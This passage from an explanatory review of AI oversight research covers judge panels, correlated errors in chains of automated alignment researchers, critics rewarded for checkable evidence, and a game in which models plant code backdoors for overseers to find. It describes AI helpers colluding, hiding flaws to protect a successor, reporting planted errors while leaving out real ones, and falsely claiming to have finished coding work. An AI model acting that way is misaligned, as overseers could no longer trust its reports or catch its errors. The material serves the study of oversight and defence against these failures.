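Using a different model still has advantages. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recommends it because models tend to score their own outputs more favourably and copies of one model might collude. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also cites research in which a varied panel of small models beat a single large judge on several tests. However, no way of combining the votes can reveal an error that every judge approves.

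In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of automated researchers helps people decide whether the next generation is safe. They argue that shared errors could ruin the whole chain even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. The mistakes that survive training will be those that human reviewers tend to miss, and some will be unlike human mistakes. For example, a model might name a file `scheming_test.py`, revealing to the model under test that it is being tested.

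A second problem arises when people combine the results, because studies run by copies of one model may share a faulty assumption. Bowkis and colleagues think recursive reward modelling and debate may fail here, because neither has a good way to combine correlated evidence. Other sciences can correct such errors later, as physics did when it abandoned the aether, but a developer might discover this one only after deploying a dangerous model. This argument doesn't establish how often such errors would occur or how many a careful developer would catch.

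### Helpers that don't report what they find

A helper may also recognise a flaw and not report it. If raters penalise false alarms heavily, training can teach a critic to withhold criticisms it is unsure about. A model with goals of its own might hide flaws to protect a successor that shares those goals. Models already misreport their own work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite an OpenAI result in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task 29% of the time.

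Rewarding a critic for every flaw it reports would discourage it from staying silent but encourage it to invent flaws. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) counts a criticism only if it comes with evidence that a verifier can check within a fixed budget. For the `/safedir` function, that evidence could be a path that gets past the check. Such evidence is especially useful in a chain of helpers, because a person can try the path without trusting the critic or any earlier helper. A report of no flaws comes with no such evidence, so people who approve an answer on that basis still depend on the helper.

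Another way to reward useful criticism is to check whether it leads to a better answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model revises them. The researchers keep a critique for training only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct. The method bridges a capability gap but, like the training by Kirchner and colleagues, it needs known correct answers.

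Developers can also plant errors and count how many the helper reports. The Backdoor Code game comes close to this. One model added a hidden fault to a program, and the overseer judged five separate times whether the program contained a backdoor. More capable attackers produced more working backdoors, but these were no better hidden. That is good news for overseers, although Engels and colleagues say that people would often find these backdoors obvious.

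The game measured whether overseers could find the faults, which they had no reason to hide. A helper protecting another model could report the planted errors and leave out the real ones, if it could tell them apart. Planted errors are therefore a better test of a helper's ability than of its honesty. Leike's comparison between what a model can detect and what it reports tests honesty more directly, but it also depends on flaws that people already know about.

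*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends matched comparisons to find out whether oversight still works after a system changes. For recursive reward modelling, researchers could train several successive agents on tasks with hidden answers. At each step, some people would judge the new agent with its predecessor's help and others without it. Researchers could then repeat the test with a helper from a separate series, trained on different data. If people caught many more errors with the outside helper, and the gap grew from step to step, the original series would be passing on its blind spots.
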